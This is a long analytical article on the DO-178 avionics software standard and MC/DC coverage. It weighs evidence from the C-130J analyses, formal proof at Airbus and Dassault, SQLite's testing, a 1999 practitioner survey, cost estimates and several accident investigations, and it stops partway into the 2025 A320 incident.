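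Dewi Daniels had led one of the analysis teams, at Lloyd's Register, and later spent six months at Lockheed helping to write the aircraft's software safety case. In *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (Daniels, 2014), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, he identified the aircraft as the Lockheed C-130J and warned that the figures needed careful reading. In *Thorough Test Suite?* (Daniels, 2019), he objected that the analysts, short of time, had examined the code before its developers tested it, and that most of it had not yet been through the DO-178B verification process. He added that the published rates included all of the analysts' roughly seven categories of anomaly, from defects that could cause a catastrophic failure to spelling mistakes in documents.

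Daniels analysed the worst C program, which had an anomaly for every two lines. Its design did not match the requirements, and its code did not match the design. He was told afterwards that the supplier had never developed safety-critical software before and had used a single contractor to write the code. Although the program supplied the most striking number in the table, it is not evidence of the quality of certified code, because the engineer who reviewed it for certification rejected it and Lockheed bought a replacement elsewhere.

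Chapman, who had worked on the aircraft's mission computer, asked in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019) whether all the code had been untested or only the parts that Lloyd's Register examined, and whether those parts were the Level A and Level B systems that German had compared. Daniels replied that Lloyd's Register had analysed about half the software and another company, Aerosystems, the other half. Both had looked only at Levels A and B, because analysing everything would have cost too much. Daniels said that some of the software might have been through the full process, but the majority had not.

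This reply invalidates the comparison between Levels A and B. MC/DC comes late in verification, so if the analysts examined most of the code before that stage, they compared the levels before MC/DC could have made a difference. Even the dead code fits Daniels's account, since structural coverage analysis is the step that should expose it. Counting spelling mistakes alongside functional defects would also hide a modest difference in the functional defects.

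His account also has weaknesses. He wrote about two decades after the event, and his claims about how much code was untested grew stronger between 2014 and 2019. In 2014 he was managing director of Verocel's British company, which had a commercial interest in the reputation of DO-178. He contacted German, who did not respond, and nobody has published a list showing which programs had been tested. Still, anyone who claims that two groups are equivalent has to support the claim, and German's article has too little detail to do so. Martyn Thomas, a software engineer who had cited the article on the same list in 2014, asked whether it should be withdrawn and said that it "certainly misled me".

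Daniels does accept the ranking by language, in which the SPARK program had a lower rate than the average Ada program, which had a lower rate than the average C program. But there was only one SPARK program, and the best C program did better than the average Ada program. A supplier's skill may explain as much of the difference as its choice of language.

### Proof in place of tests at Airbus and Dassault

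The SPARK program on the C-130J was also unusual because, as Daniels recalled, its developers used mathematical proof to check the code against its specification. Two French-based aircraft makers later used proof for work that others do by testing or manual analysis. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013), whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, describes how both companies did this.

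Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus began moving proof tools from research into its development teams in 2001. Airbus used a method called unit proof to replace some unit tests, which check one function at a time, on parts of the critical software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. An engineer first writes each low-level requirement as a contract in formal logic, which states what must be true before and after a function runs. A programmer then writes the function in C, and a tool tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract for every input the contract allows.

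For the thrust reverser, the contract could require `permit` to be true exactly when both wheel sensors report weight and the altitude is below 10. If the programmer types `or` for `and`, or `<= 10` for `< 10`, the proof fails. It would also fail for the mistakes that MC/DC missed in the worked example, including the `xor` and the forgotten condition in the split expression, because it does not depend on which inputs a tester chooses.

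Structural coverage has no meaning when nobody runs the program. DO-333, the supplement to DO-178C on formal methods, lists four activities that take its place:

- **Cover.** The team shows that it has proved every requirement, and justifies every assumption behind the proofs. A proof that assumes an altitude sensor never reads below zero offers no assurance if the real one does.
- **Complete.** The requirements must specify an output for every possible input, and the input conditions for every output. This check would expose a reverser requirement that ignored invalid altitudes. Moy and Ledinot accept that formal methods still cannot find every missing requirement, such as the one about the engine being at idle.
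- **Dataflow.** The team checks that each output depends only on the inputs that the design intended. The leftover line that let a maintenance flag open the reverser would show up here as an unexpected link between `maintenance_mode` and `permit`.
- **Extraneous.** Someone looks for code that no requirement calls for. This stays a task for human reviewers, because any practical tool would miss some unreachable code.

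Airbus still tested the assembled program against the high-level requirements, including its timing and its interaction with the hardware. Since the proofs concerned the C code, engineers also had to check that the compiler preserved the proved properties in the machine code. Under DO-178B, Airbus had to persuade the authorities to accept unit proof as an alternative method. DO-178C and its formal methods supplement now provide for it directly.

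Starting in 2004, a group at Dassault experimented with proof on the flight control software of Falcon business jets. A tool generates the software's C code from a graphical model. The group wanted to show that abnormal inputs could not violate any of a few hundred assumptions in the model, such as the permitted range of a number passed to a library function. Engineers had previously argued this by hand because they considered tests for it costly and inconclusive. The proof tools also checked for run-time errors such as numbers too large to store. They proved about 85 percent of the assumptions by calculating the range of values each variable could take, and the rest by logical deduction.

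The reported savings are modest and depend on repeated use. Airbus found that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, particularly when engineers had to change the software later, but Moy and Ledinot give no figure for the saving. For Dassault, they estimate that manual analysis took about a person-month per release. Setting up the proof took about as long, so it saved nothing on a single release. The team could then rerun the proof and save about a person-month on each later release, until a substantial change to the algorithms required revisiting the setup. Over ten similar releases, the saving would be about nine person-months.

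These estimates come from people with a stake in the method, who worked for the two aircraft makers, a research institute and software analysis companies. The estimates do not show how many errors proof found that testing would have missed, or the reverse. The Airbus case is good evidence that an authority will accept proof in place of some unit tests on large aircraft, and that the company thought proof worth continuing for more than a decade. It is weaker evidence that the resulting software has fewer faults. The Dassault figures do not compare proof with testing, because proof replaced manual analysis there.

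### SQLite

SQLite is an open-source database library that runs inside other programs. It is uncertified, but its developers test its core to 100 percent MC/DC, and because they work in public, anyone can see which faults were found afterwards. According to a description of its testing updated in April 2026, SQLite has about 156,000 lines of code and 590 times as much test code. The tests that reach full coverage include about 50,000 distinct cases, which a full run repeats with different settings for a total of 2.4 million.

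The developers use branch coverage to reach MC/DC. C skips conditions that can no longer change the result, so each condition compiles into its own branch, and they argue that covering every branch is therefore very nearly the same as MC/DC. The main exception is a single check on several bits at once, for which they add markers that force a test of each bit. They also mark defensive conditions that should always be true or always be false, and exclude them from the coverage measurement. In this project, as in certified ones, 100 percent coverage therefore does not mean that tests reached everything.

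The developers call full coverage "an extremely effective method for locating and preventing bugs", but they give no count of the bugs it caught. They write in most detail about the confidence it gives them to make changes, because the tests are likely to show when a change to one part of the program has an unintended effect on another. They credit full coverage with making many recent features and speed improvements possible. They also call it laborious, and doubt that it would be worth the effort for a typical application.

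The limits of SQLite's testing became visible in 2014 with American Fuzzy Lop, a fuzzer that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and keeps those that trigger new behavior. It found many failed internal checks in SQLite, a fair number of crashes and a few wrong answers. From late 2018, the SQLite developers' own fuzzer altered both the query and the database file at once, and found obscure faults that earlier fuzzers had missed. The researcher Manuel Rigger built tools specifically to detect wrong answers and found many, mostly in unusual conversions between data types. Some of the faults he found were in features the developers had not yet released.

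The developers see a conflict between MC/DC and fuzzing. MC/DC discourages defensive code because tests cannot reach its branches, but defensive code stops malicious inputs from doing damage. In their experience, MC/DC helps make code robust in normal use, while fuzzing helps make it robust against attack. They now spend most of their testing computer time on fuzzing but have kept MC/DC, partly because it lets them quickly fix the bugs that fuzzers find, with little risk of breaking something else.

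A much older SQLite fault came to light in 2026. SQLite can write changes to a separate file, the write-ahead log, and copy them into the main database later in a step called a checkpoint. If one connection wrote at a particular moment during another's checkpoint, SQLite could treat some changes as copied when they were not, and lose them. According to the developers' notice, quoted in the blog post *SQLite WAL-Reset Bug* (2026), the bug was probably in every version from July 2010 to January 2026. The developers released a fix in March.

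*How we tracked down a 16-year-old SQLite bug* (Chan, 2026) describes the months of forensic work that followed repeated outages at the networking company Tailscale. The company could not reproduce the fault on demand, and incidents came hours or weeks apart. Tailscale ran checkpoints far more often than usual, every 250 milliseconds according to a former employee, which made the very rare coincidence that triggered the bug much more likely. Scott Perry, who had spent two years looking for the same bug while working on SQLite, called the bug proof that "100% test coverage is a good start" and that critical applications need formal methods.

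MC/DC could not have helped much here, because it does not record timing. Other methods were better suited to the problem. Canonical's *Hunting a 16-year-old SQLite bug with TLA+* uses a mathematical model of the log to find a sequence of steps that triggers the fault. An engineer at Antithesis, a testing company, used its tool to run simple writes and checkpoints concurrently, with checks for lost data, and caught the bug in 15 minutes. He already knew which part of the code to examine, so his result does not show how long the tool would have taken without that hint.

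Other faults depended on circumstances that coverage does not record. *Potential database corruption in SQLite versions 3.35.0 through 3.37.1* (Hipp, 2022) describes one that could occur only if a user changed a default setting, and the developers measure coverage in the default configuration. Their stress tests found another way to corrupt a database, through disk writes that land out of order before a restart. They say this fault was present in all earlier versions that had the write-ahead log.

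### What one project can settle

HETE-2's paddle error shows that closing coverage gaps can involve more than flipping variables, and the lost writes in SQLite show that software with full MC/DC can still contain serious faults. Two cases are not enough to estimate how often coverage analysis finds an important error or how many faults a typical Level A program still contains.

A single project also rarely shows what would have happened if the testing had been done differently. Dupuy and Leveson used about 40 percent of their testing time on coverage. A second person given the same time to write more functional tests, with failed sensors and faulty clocks, might also have found the magnetometer crash. The paddle error would have been harder to find that way because its effect in the simulator was so small. A fair comparison would need at least two teams testing the same software for the same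 amount of time, and a general conclusion would need many such pairs.

Published cases are a biased sample, because a company that tried unit proof and gave it up has little reason to write about it. SQLite's faults are public because its source code and discussions are open, while makers of certified avionics seldom publish their faults. A longer list of known faults therefore does not mean that SQLite is worse. A fair comparison with a Level A program would require the avionics maker's private defect records, including the stage at which the team found each fault and how serious it was.

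## What practitioners report and what compliance costs

In the late 1990s, the FAA kept hearing that software certification cost too much and that parts of it contributed little. It asked an independent team whether the process could be made cheaper and faster without reducing safety. The team included John Knight, who had run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, and Nancy Leveson, co-author of the HETE-2 study. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports the results of the team's industry survey. Engineers may answer questions that their employers would not if they can remain anonymous.

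### The 1999 survey

Nobody keeps a list of the people who work under DO-178B, so the team could not draw a random sample. Instead, it approached companies, which could register as many qualified employees as they liked. In all, 416 people from more than 70 companies registered, 300 replied between December 1998 and February 1999, and 292 of the replies were usable. A survey centre at the University of Virginia removed names and employers before the team saw any answers.

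Only respondents with Level A experience, about 60 percent of the total, answered the questions on MC/DC. When asked how often MC/DC had found errors, 12 percent said never, 59 percent rarely, 25 percent occasionally and 4 percent frequently. Of the 116 who had found errors, 21 said some were safety-critical, 77 said none were, and 18 did not know or declined to answer. Some of the 21 may be colleagues who reported the same error.

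About 67.5 percent of respondents called the cost of MC/DC substantial, and 7 percent called it nearly prohibitive. While 47.5 percent said MC/DC was extremely or somewhat valuable, 50 percent said it had marginal value or none.

The answer "rarely" is hard to interpret. If engineers have already tested every requirement thoroughly, a later check on those tests should find little. Most respondents also had few projects to judge from, as about 71 percent of the whole sample had completed five or fewer under DO-178B. Someone who had found one error in four projects might well have chosen "rarely", even if that error could have brought down an aircraft. One respondent commented that the errors MC/DC found were rare but the hardest to find. Another said that knowing about the objective in advance had improved the design, a benefit that a count of errors would miss.

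Not everyone used MC/DC as DO-178B intends. About 59 percent ran requirements-based tests first and used the results to decide whether they needed more, but 32.5 percent measured structural coverage separately from those tests. Thirteen people said they did not perform MC/DC on either source code or machine code, although all of them were supposed to have worked on Level A software. Hayhurst and colleagues did not report whether the people who found errors used a different method from those who didn't, and suggested this as a follow-up study. The answer would matter because, in experiments by Gay and colleagues, coverage worked better as a check on existing tests than as a target for creating them.

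The survey also covered a less well-known Level A task, tracing source code to machine code to find anything the compiler added. About 57 percent of the Level A respondents did this, and three quarters of those had to do extra verification as a result. Of the respondents who did extra verification, 41 percent found additional errors, and half of those said that some were safety-related. Overall, about one Level A respondent in eleven had found a safety-related error this way.

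### MC/DC beside the other practices

The survey also asked respondents to rate the value and cost of other DO-178B practices, and to say how much effort their company would put into each if the standard did not require it.

| Practice | Extremely or somewhat valuable | Cost substantial or worse | Company would do as much, or almost as much, unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance | 57 to 79% (three separate objectives) | 32% | 73% |
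| Traceability | 87% | 55% | 66% |
| Independence | 82% | 48% | 58.5% |
| Tool qualification | No figure | 40% | Under 37% |
| MC/DC | 47.5% | 74.5% | 24% |

Traceability is the most useful comparison for MC/DC, because a majority of respondents called it costly too. But 91 percent used traceability links to decide which tests to repeat after a change, and 81 percent used them to work out what a change would affect, so traceability helps developers do their own work. MC/DC mostly benefits passengers and the certification authority, so a company's reluctance to pay for it voluntarily is weak evidence that it doesn't work. A requirement is most useful where the people who pay don't get the benefit. Half of the engineers who had used MC/DC saw little or no value in it, which is stronger evidence against it, although this was their opinion and not a count of errors.

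The answers on derived requirements are more worrying than those on MC/DC. Only 9 percent of respondents said they sent these requirements for a safety assessment, as DO-178B required. Another 40 percent looked for a loosely related higher-level requirement and linked the derived one to it. If the reverser team did this with its rule about invalid altitudes, the trace records would look complete and the safety engineers would not be told how the rule could affect pilots on a wet runway. Yet 22.6 percent of all respondents said that a derived requirement had led to a safety-related change in a system's design.

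About 28 percent had worked on a DO-178B-compliant system in which a software-related error led to a service bulletin or an airworthiness directive, the FAA's mandatory order to correct a fault. They named 146 causes, of which 69 were in the requirements, 32 in the design and 35 in the code.

### How far the answers still hold

The companies, all in the United States, chose who took part. Many of the questions came from complaints at two industry workshops, which may have encouraged respondents to dwell on what annoyed them. Hayhurst and colleagues thought the sample represented the industry fairly, but they had no figures on the whole population to compare it with. The 72 percent response rate is high, though, and over 65 percent of respondents had worked in aviation software for at least ten years.

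The answers are also more than 25 years old and concern DO-178B. No later survey seems to have repeated the questions on MC/DC. *Assessment of Software Development Tools for Safety-Critical, Real-Time Systems* (Kornecki, Brixius and colleagues, 2007) reports industry views collected in 2002 and 2004, but only on development tools and with a limited response. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), a qualitative study, reports that people in aerospace seemed confident in DO-178C but often criticised subjective audits and a lack of automation. The complaint about audits was already common in 1999.

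### Verification's share of the cost

Published estimates of what verification costs differ widely, partly because they are shares of different totals.

- Brat, in *Reducing V&V cost of flight critical systems*, puts verification and validation at 75 percent of the cost of developing an airliner's software. Brat, who leads a software engineering group at NASA, attributes this mostly to DO-178B's reliance on testing and MC/DC.
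- His slides, *Advanced Software V&V for Civil Aviation and Autonomy*, put it at 40 to 50 percent of software cost.
- Storm (2009), in *Toward Practical Formal Analysis of Flight Control Systems*, a Lockheed Martin presentation, says that testing takes over a third of the cost of developing a whole system.
- *Testing Critical Software*, by engineers who work on such systems, gives 25 to 50 percent of development cost, based on their own experience and a source from 1984.

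Brat's two figures may conflict less than they seem to. A chart on the same slide divides a typical aviation budget into 50 percent software verification, 20 percent software development and 30 percent everything else. Verification would then be about 71 percent of the software cost (50 parts out of 70), and the "40 to 50 percent" would fit better as a share of the whole budget. Brat gives no source for any of these numbers, so although they appear under NASA's name, they can't be taken as NASA measurements.

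"Roughly half, and possibly more" is a reasonable summary for software. None of these estimates separates what the standard adds from what a careful developer would spend anyway, including on testing flight controls. The most concrete public figure for coverage alone is the 40 percent of testing time on HETE-2, one small uncertified project.

### Cost per line

Estimates of certification cost per line of code circulate widely, usually without evidence. Black Duck's *Coverity Risk Mitigation for DO-178C*, a 2025 white paper from a company that sells code-analysis tools, puts the cost at $25 to $100 per line, or $2.5 million to $10 million for 100,000 lines. The paper cites no source, and a high figure helps the company sell a product that promises savings.

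*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of research on a formal verification tool, repeats three figures from other sources: certifying a complex Level A system costs upwards of $25 million, its developers write 3 to 12 lines of code a day, and each line costs about $100. The last two figures are consistent only near 12 lines a day. At that rate, $100 per line implies that an engineer costs $1,200 a day, which is plausible for an American aerospace company once overheads are included. At 3 lines a day, it implies an implausibly low $300. If an engineer who writes 3 lines a day also costs $1,200, each line costs $400.

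Black Duck's figure is also a price for certification, whereas the one in *ESBMC* comes from developers' overall productivity and so includes writing the software. Comparing the two, or budgeting from either, requires knowing which activities each one covers.

### The step from one level to the next

Hilderman, a consultant, gives the most detailed figures by software level in *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*. His baseline is consumer or financial software of medium quality. He says that Level D costs 15 percent more than this baseline and that Level C takes 35 percent more effort than Level D. The increases from C to B and from B to A are much smaller. His firm, AFuzion, sells compliance training and advice, and he bases the figures on data from its own projects, which he has not published.

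His figures are not quite consistent. A Level C project would cost about 55 percent more than the baseline (1.15 × 1.35 ≈ 1.55), but he also says that DO-178C raises initial software engineering costs by 25 to 40 percent. That range could fit a mixture of Level D and Level C software, but not a Level A project. In *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (2014), he estimated that the older DO-178B raised costs by 20 to 40 percent and said that DO-178C could raise them further.

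The ranking of the cost increases between levels is more credible than their sizes. The step from Level D to Level C also adds the most objectives. Hilderman argues that thorough tests of low-level requirements already cover 80 to 90 percent or more of the branches, so Level B's decision coverage adds little work. Chilenski's count supports a similar conclusion for Level A, since most expressions in his avionics code were too short for MC/DC to add any tests.

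Most of the Level A engineers in the 1999 survey nevertheless called the cost of MC/DC substantial. They may have counted the cost of tests that decision coverage would have required anyway, and much of the analysis was still manual at the time. Both the survey and Hilderman could be right if MC/DC is expensive but adds little to a budget that already includes low-level testing, independent reviews and decision coverage.

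### Where the money goes

The cost of a change depends on how many linked records it affects, so the number of lines changed is a poor guide. Suppose the safety engineers lower the reverser controller's altitude limit from 10 feet to 8. The programmer edits one number, but the team then has to revise the high-level requirement and the low-level requirements derived from it, review each of them again, and have someone independent check the code. Testers replace the boundary cases at 9, 10 and 11 feet, run the new cases along with any other tests the change could affect, and measure coverage again. Someone also updates the trace links and version records.

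Finding faults late makes this worse. Brat says, again without a source, that developers introduce 80 to 90 percent of faults between the requirements and the code, but the current process catches 96 percent of faults in testing, after all the records have been produced. NASA has been building tools that check designs earlier. In one trial on a model of a transport aircraft, its researchers formally verified 17 of 20 guidance requirements; the other three concerned behaviour that the model did not include. Brat believes such tools will save money but reports no measured savings. Airbus and Dassault have reported some savings from proof, mainly on repeated releases.

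Documentation adds to the cost. In the 1999 survey, 55 percent of respondents had been required to update documents near the end of a project even though the changes did not affect safety or maintenance, and in 61 percent of those cases the updates delayed approval. Black Duck says developers write a significant part of the required documentation after the code, by working backwards from it. Requirements written this way have the same weakness as tests generated from the code, so the project pays for requirements-based testing without getting its main benefit.

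Some of the cost came from the FAA. Of 52 respondents who had dealt with more than one of its certification offices, 39 had received inconsistent guidance in the previous three years, and 61 percent of those said it caused major extra costs. Half of the respondents who knew their main office well enough to rate it said the FAA had gone back on a verbal agreement, most often because its staff had changed.

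Testing on the real equipment adds expense that developers of ordinary software avoid. DO-178C requires tests on the target computer for anything the hardware could affect, such as timing and interrupts, and a project may have only a few of these computers. Measuring coverage makes this testing harder because many of the tools that Santhanam and colleagues list insert extra instructions, or probes, to record what has run. Probes make the program larger and slower, so teams often run the tests again without them to confirm that the flight version gives the same results.

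Tracing source code to machine code by hand is laborious, but automation has made some progress. In *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska (2015) describe a tool for this task and another for checking the data and calls between components. They built both for an Airbus control system, and the certification authorities accepted the resulting workflow for Level A.

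### Qualifying the tools

Automation also adds costs, because teams must qualify tools whose output nobody checks, including many besides coverage tools. A compiler normally doesn't need to be qualified because the team tests the machine code it produces.

How much evidence a tool needs depends on the harm it could do and on the software level. A companion document, DO-330, defines five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. DO-178C sorts tools by three criteria:

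- **Criterion 1:** the tool's output becomes part of the flying software. A generator that writes the reverser's code from a diagram could type `or` where the diagram has `and`.
- **Criterion 2:** the tool automates one verification step, and the team uses the result to skip or reduce another. It could miss an error that the skipped step would have caught. At Levels A and B such a tool needs TQL-4.
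- **Criterion 3:** the tool automates a verification step and replaces nothing else. An ordinary coverage tool belongs here and needs only TQL-5.

For qualification at TQL-5, Black Duck gives customers a description of what its tool should do, a set of test cases and instructions for running them. The customer runs the tests on its own installation and records the results. The qualification covers only the system being certified, so the customer has to repeat at least part of the work for its next project. TÜV SÜD, a testing company, has also certified that the tool meets IEC 61508-3's requirements for support tools.

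In the 1999 survey, 60 percent of the people with experience of qualification called its cost small or negligible. 57 percent had discovered an error in a verification tool through qualification, and 44 percent had discovered one in a development tool. Kornecki and colleagues were more pessimistic about development tools, calling their qualification "hardly acceptable from the business perspective". Under DO-178B, a code generator for Level A software had to meet the same objectives as that software, even though it ran on an office workstation, and few tools had qualified. The two results are compatible, because the 1999 question about cost covered both kinds of tool, and DO-178B's requirements for verification tools were less demanding.

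### Free MC/DC measurement in compilers

When asked in 1999 what made MC/DC difficult, many respondents said they needed inexpensive tools. Commercial products followed, but for years the common free compilers measured only statement and branch coverage. *Modified Condition/Decision Coverage in the GNU Compiler Collection* (Kvalsvik, 2025) describes how this changed. The commercial Green Hills compiler gained built-in MC/DC measurement in 2019. The free compiler Clang added it in 2023 for decisions of up to six conditions and relaxed that limit in 2024. GCC, the other widely used free compiler, added it in version 14 in 2024, with code Kvalsvik wrote.

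GCC measures masking MC/DC, the form that Chilenski recommended. For the reverser's decision, `left_weight and right_weight and (altitude < 10)`, the compiled program checks the conditions in order and stops at the first false one. GCC adds a few instructions that record whether each checked condition is true or false. If `right_weight` is false, the decision is false regardless of `left_weight`, so the program erases its record that `left_weight` was true. The program then adds the remaining records to a running total.

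Coverage is complete when the total contains both true and false for each of the three conditions, which is six entries. The test with all three conditions true supplies three entries, and each of the three tests with one false condition supplies one more. A tester would choose the same four tests by hand. The compiler works out in advance which records to erase, so the program does little extra work as it runs.

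Kvalsvik tested the feature on C, C++, D and Rust but not on Ada, which many avionics programs use, though he thinks it might work there. GCC 14 also limits a decision to 32 or 64 conditions, depending on the target computer, but almost no real code would exceed that. Even Clang's original limit of six would have covered more than 98 percent of the expressions in Chilenski's sample.

A certified project that relies on the compiler's coverage figures without checking them still has to qualify the coverage function. It would have to write the tool's requirements and tests itself or pay someone for them, because a free compiler does not come with a vendor's qualification package. Santhanam and colleagues found anomalies in all three commercial tools they tried, which is a good reason not to skip this step. Nobody seems to have published a figure for how much built-in measurement saves. It should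 remove the licence fee and much of the manual analysis, but engineers still have to work out why a piece of code never ran and write the missing test or requirement.

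## What the service record and accident investigations show

Supporters of DO-178 often defend its cost by pointing to aviation's safety record. Graydon and Holloway report that much of the support for software standards consists of this observation or examples of problems that a good standard should address. They cite one researcher who claims that such standards have sharply reduced accidents in aviation and some other industries.

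Claims about the safety record of certified software vary in strength. One is that the standards lowered accident rates, which is a claim about cause. Another is that software has never caused a fatal airliner accident, which only describes the record and became hard to maintain after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The narrowest and most defensible claim is that few or no fatal airliner accidents have been traced to code that failed to meet its requirements. This claim covers only the task DO-178 addresses, which is getting from requirements to correct code.

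No published measurement supports any of these versions. Graydon and Holloway point out that nobody has measured the correlation between following a standard and operating safely. An accurate measurement would be hard because the standards have changed over the years and some assessors seem more lenient than others. The evidence for the narrow version is that people have read accident reports and not found a counterexample.

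### How much a clean record can prove

Flight hours in service amount to a very long test, so Butler and Finelli's arithmetic applies to them. A fleet of 10,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a century to complete the 3 billion failure-free hours in their calculation. Adding up the hours of all the world's airliners reaches that total sooner, but the result is an average over many different programs. Whenever a manufacturer changes a program, the count for the new version starts again at zero.

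Most software failures do not cause an accident. Critical functions usually run on several computers that check one another, and two pilots can take over. The record therefore reflects the software, the rest of the aircraft and the crew together. A program could fail far more often than its target rate while the other defences prevented accidents.

There is also no comparison group, because no airline flies a similar fleet with software built to another standard. Accident rates fell over the same decades for many reasons, including better engines and training. Software contributed too, but through the functions it performs rather than how its developers tested it. Graydon and Holloway give the example of the enhanced ground proximity warning system, which keeps crews from flying a working aircraft into the ground and is far too complex to build in simple hardware. The published comparison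 between software levels, from the C-130J, can't replace the missing comparison group, because the analysts examined most of that code before its developers had finished verifying it.

Code errors do reach service. They led to some of the service bulletins and airworthiness directives that engineers described in the 1999 survey for the FAA. A count of fatal accidents leaves out all of these errors.

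A table of fatal accidents also leaves out a current fault in two versions of the 737 MAX's flight management software, which would count as a success in such a table. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reports that automatic vertical guidance can disengage during an aborted landing if the pilots have changed the programmed flight plan. An airline told Boeing about this in November 2024, and in February 2025 Boeing decided it was not a safety issue. Boeing opened a formal safety review in 2026 after operators sent more information, and at first planned a correction for 2028. Southwest and United have told Boeing that they will not accept new aircraft with the software. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that the fault is only one of many bugs that led US airlines to avoid the update.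 The fault may never hurt anyone, because autopilot keeps working when it occurs and pilots train to land without the guidance.

### The Boeing 777 near Perth, 2005

On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when its displays warned the pilots that it was close to both its maximum speed and its stalling speed. The aircraft then pitched up by itself and climbed to about 41,000 feet, while its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots and the stall warning went off. The crew regained control and returned to Perth, and nobody was hurt.

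The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) reported in 2007 that the false readings came from a unit that measures the aircraft's motion. The unit has six accelerometers, more than it needs, so that it can stop using a faulty one and keep working. One accelerometer had failed in June 2001, and the unit had stopped using it. When a second one failed during the 2005 flight, a software error allowed the unit to start using the first one again. The autopilot and the flight control computers then acted on the false readings.

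The software put a broken sensor back in use, which nobody wanted, so it was wrong in the ordinary sense. Whether it broke a written requirement is less clear. The ATSB explained that certification depended on testing the software against its specified requirements, and that the test requirements had not included the conditions of this flight. Because the omission came before the tests, this is closer to a missing requirement than to a programming error.

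More structural coverage would probably not have found the fault, which needed two failures in a particular order. Coverage does not record what happened to the equipment beforehand, so a tester could test the code that rejects a sensor separately from the code that chooses among the others and still report full MC/DC on both. A robustness test that failed one accelerometer, restarted the unit and then failed another would have had a better chance of finding the fault.

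### Qantas Flight 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet pitched sharply nose-down, then did so again a few minutes later. The first drop threw people who were not wearing seat belts into the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were hurt, 12 of them seriously. The pilots landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

In its 2011 final report, the ATSB traced the event to two problems that had to occur together. One of the aircraft's three air data and inertial units began sending brief false values, or spikes. Some spikes in the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) matched altitude data sent under the wrong label. The altitude of 37,000 feet, read as an angle, came out at about 50 degrees, far above the angle at which the wing stalls. The investigators never found out what triggered the unit's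 fault.

The flight control computers were supposed to filter out such values, and the filter worked roughly like this:

1. The computer compared the three units' angles of attack and normally flew on the average of the first two.
2. If one of those two strayed too far from the middle value of the three, the computer ignored the new readings and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the error lasted for more than a second, the computer rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
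4. Otherwise, after 1.2 seconds, the computer went back to the current readings.

A single short spike did no harm, and neither did a permanent error. But if a second spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computer treated it as genuine and pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were about to stall.

The code did what its designers had specified, so it would count as correct under DO-178. The mistake was in the algorithm, and the ATSB called it a design limitation that Airbus's safety assessment had not identified. Structural coverage analysis would not have exposed it, because tests that use one spike at a time can run every step of the filter and make every condition take both values. The tests did not include two spikes 1.2 seconds apart, and a tester would have thought to include them only by questioning the design.

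According to the ATSB, this was the only known event of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. Even with no failures, 28 million hours would support only a claim of less than one failure in about 9 million hours. Because nobody died, Flight 72 does not count against the claim about fatal accidents.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. CBS News attributes the deaths to "defective software", which blurs a distinction that matters for DO-178.

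Boeing had added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the flight control software. When the angle of attack became too high in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time. On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a replacement part had been wrongly calibrated, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the captain countered it.

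MCAS behaved as its requirements specified. The Indonesian investigators' 2019 report attributed the error to the assumptions behind those requirements. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation, so it rated the hazard in normal flight as major, two steps below catastrophic, and allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other warnings that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. A stricter software level would have required more thorough testing against the same requirements, which the software would have passed.

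The accidents include one case of software that violated a requirement. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to show an "AOA DISAGREE" message when its two angle-of-attack sensors differed, but the display software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought. Boeing said in 2019 that its engineers had found the error in 2017 and postponed the fix to a later update. The Indonesian investigators listed the missing message among the contributing factors because it could have helped mechanics find the bad sensor before the fatal flight.

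This error is the kind of thing that DO-178's tests should catch. In simplified form, the code might have read:

`show_message := sensors_disagree and indicator_fitted`

MC/DC requires a test in which the sensors disagree and the indicator is absent. That test fails and exposes the error if the tester takes the expected result from Boeing's requirement, but it passes if the supplier's own requirements already contained the link to the indicator. Boeing's public account does not make clear which happened.

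The code that moved the stabiliser met its requirements. Other code, which did not meet its requirements, was a lesser factor. The claim that no fatal accident was caused by code that broke its requirements is therefore fair only if "caused" excludes contributing factors.

### The Airbus A320 software withdrawn in 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air pitched down and lost about 100 feet before the autopilot corrected the descent. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial database of the American investigators' records. The French investigators write in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* (BEA) that the movement lasted four or five seconds and probably happened as control passed between two of the aircraft's elevator and aileron computers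 (ELACs). The airline's fault report, reproduced in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, listed the second ELAC as the source.

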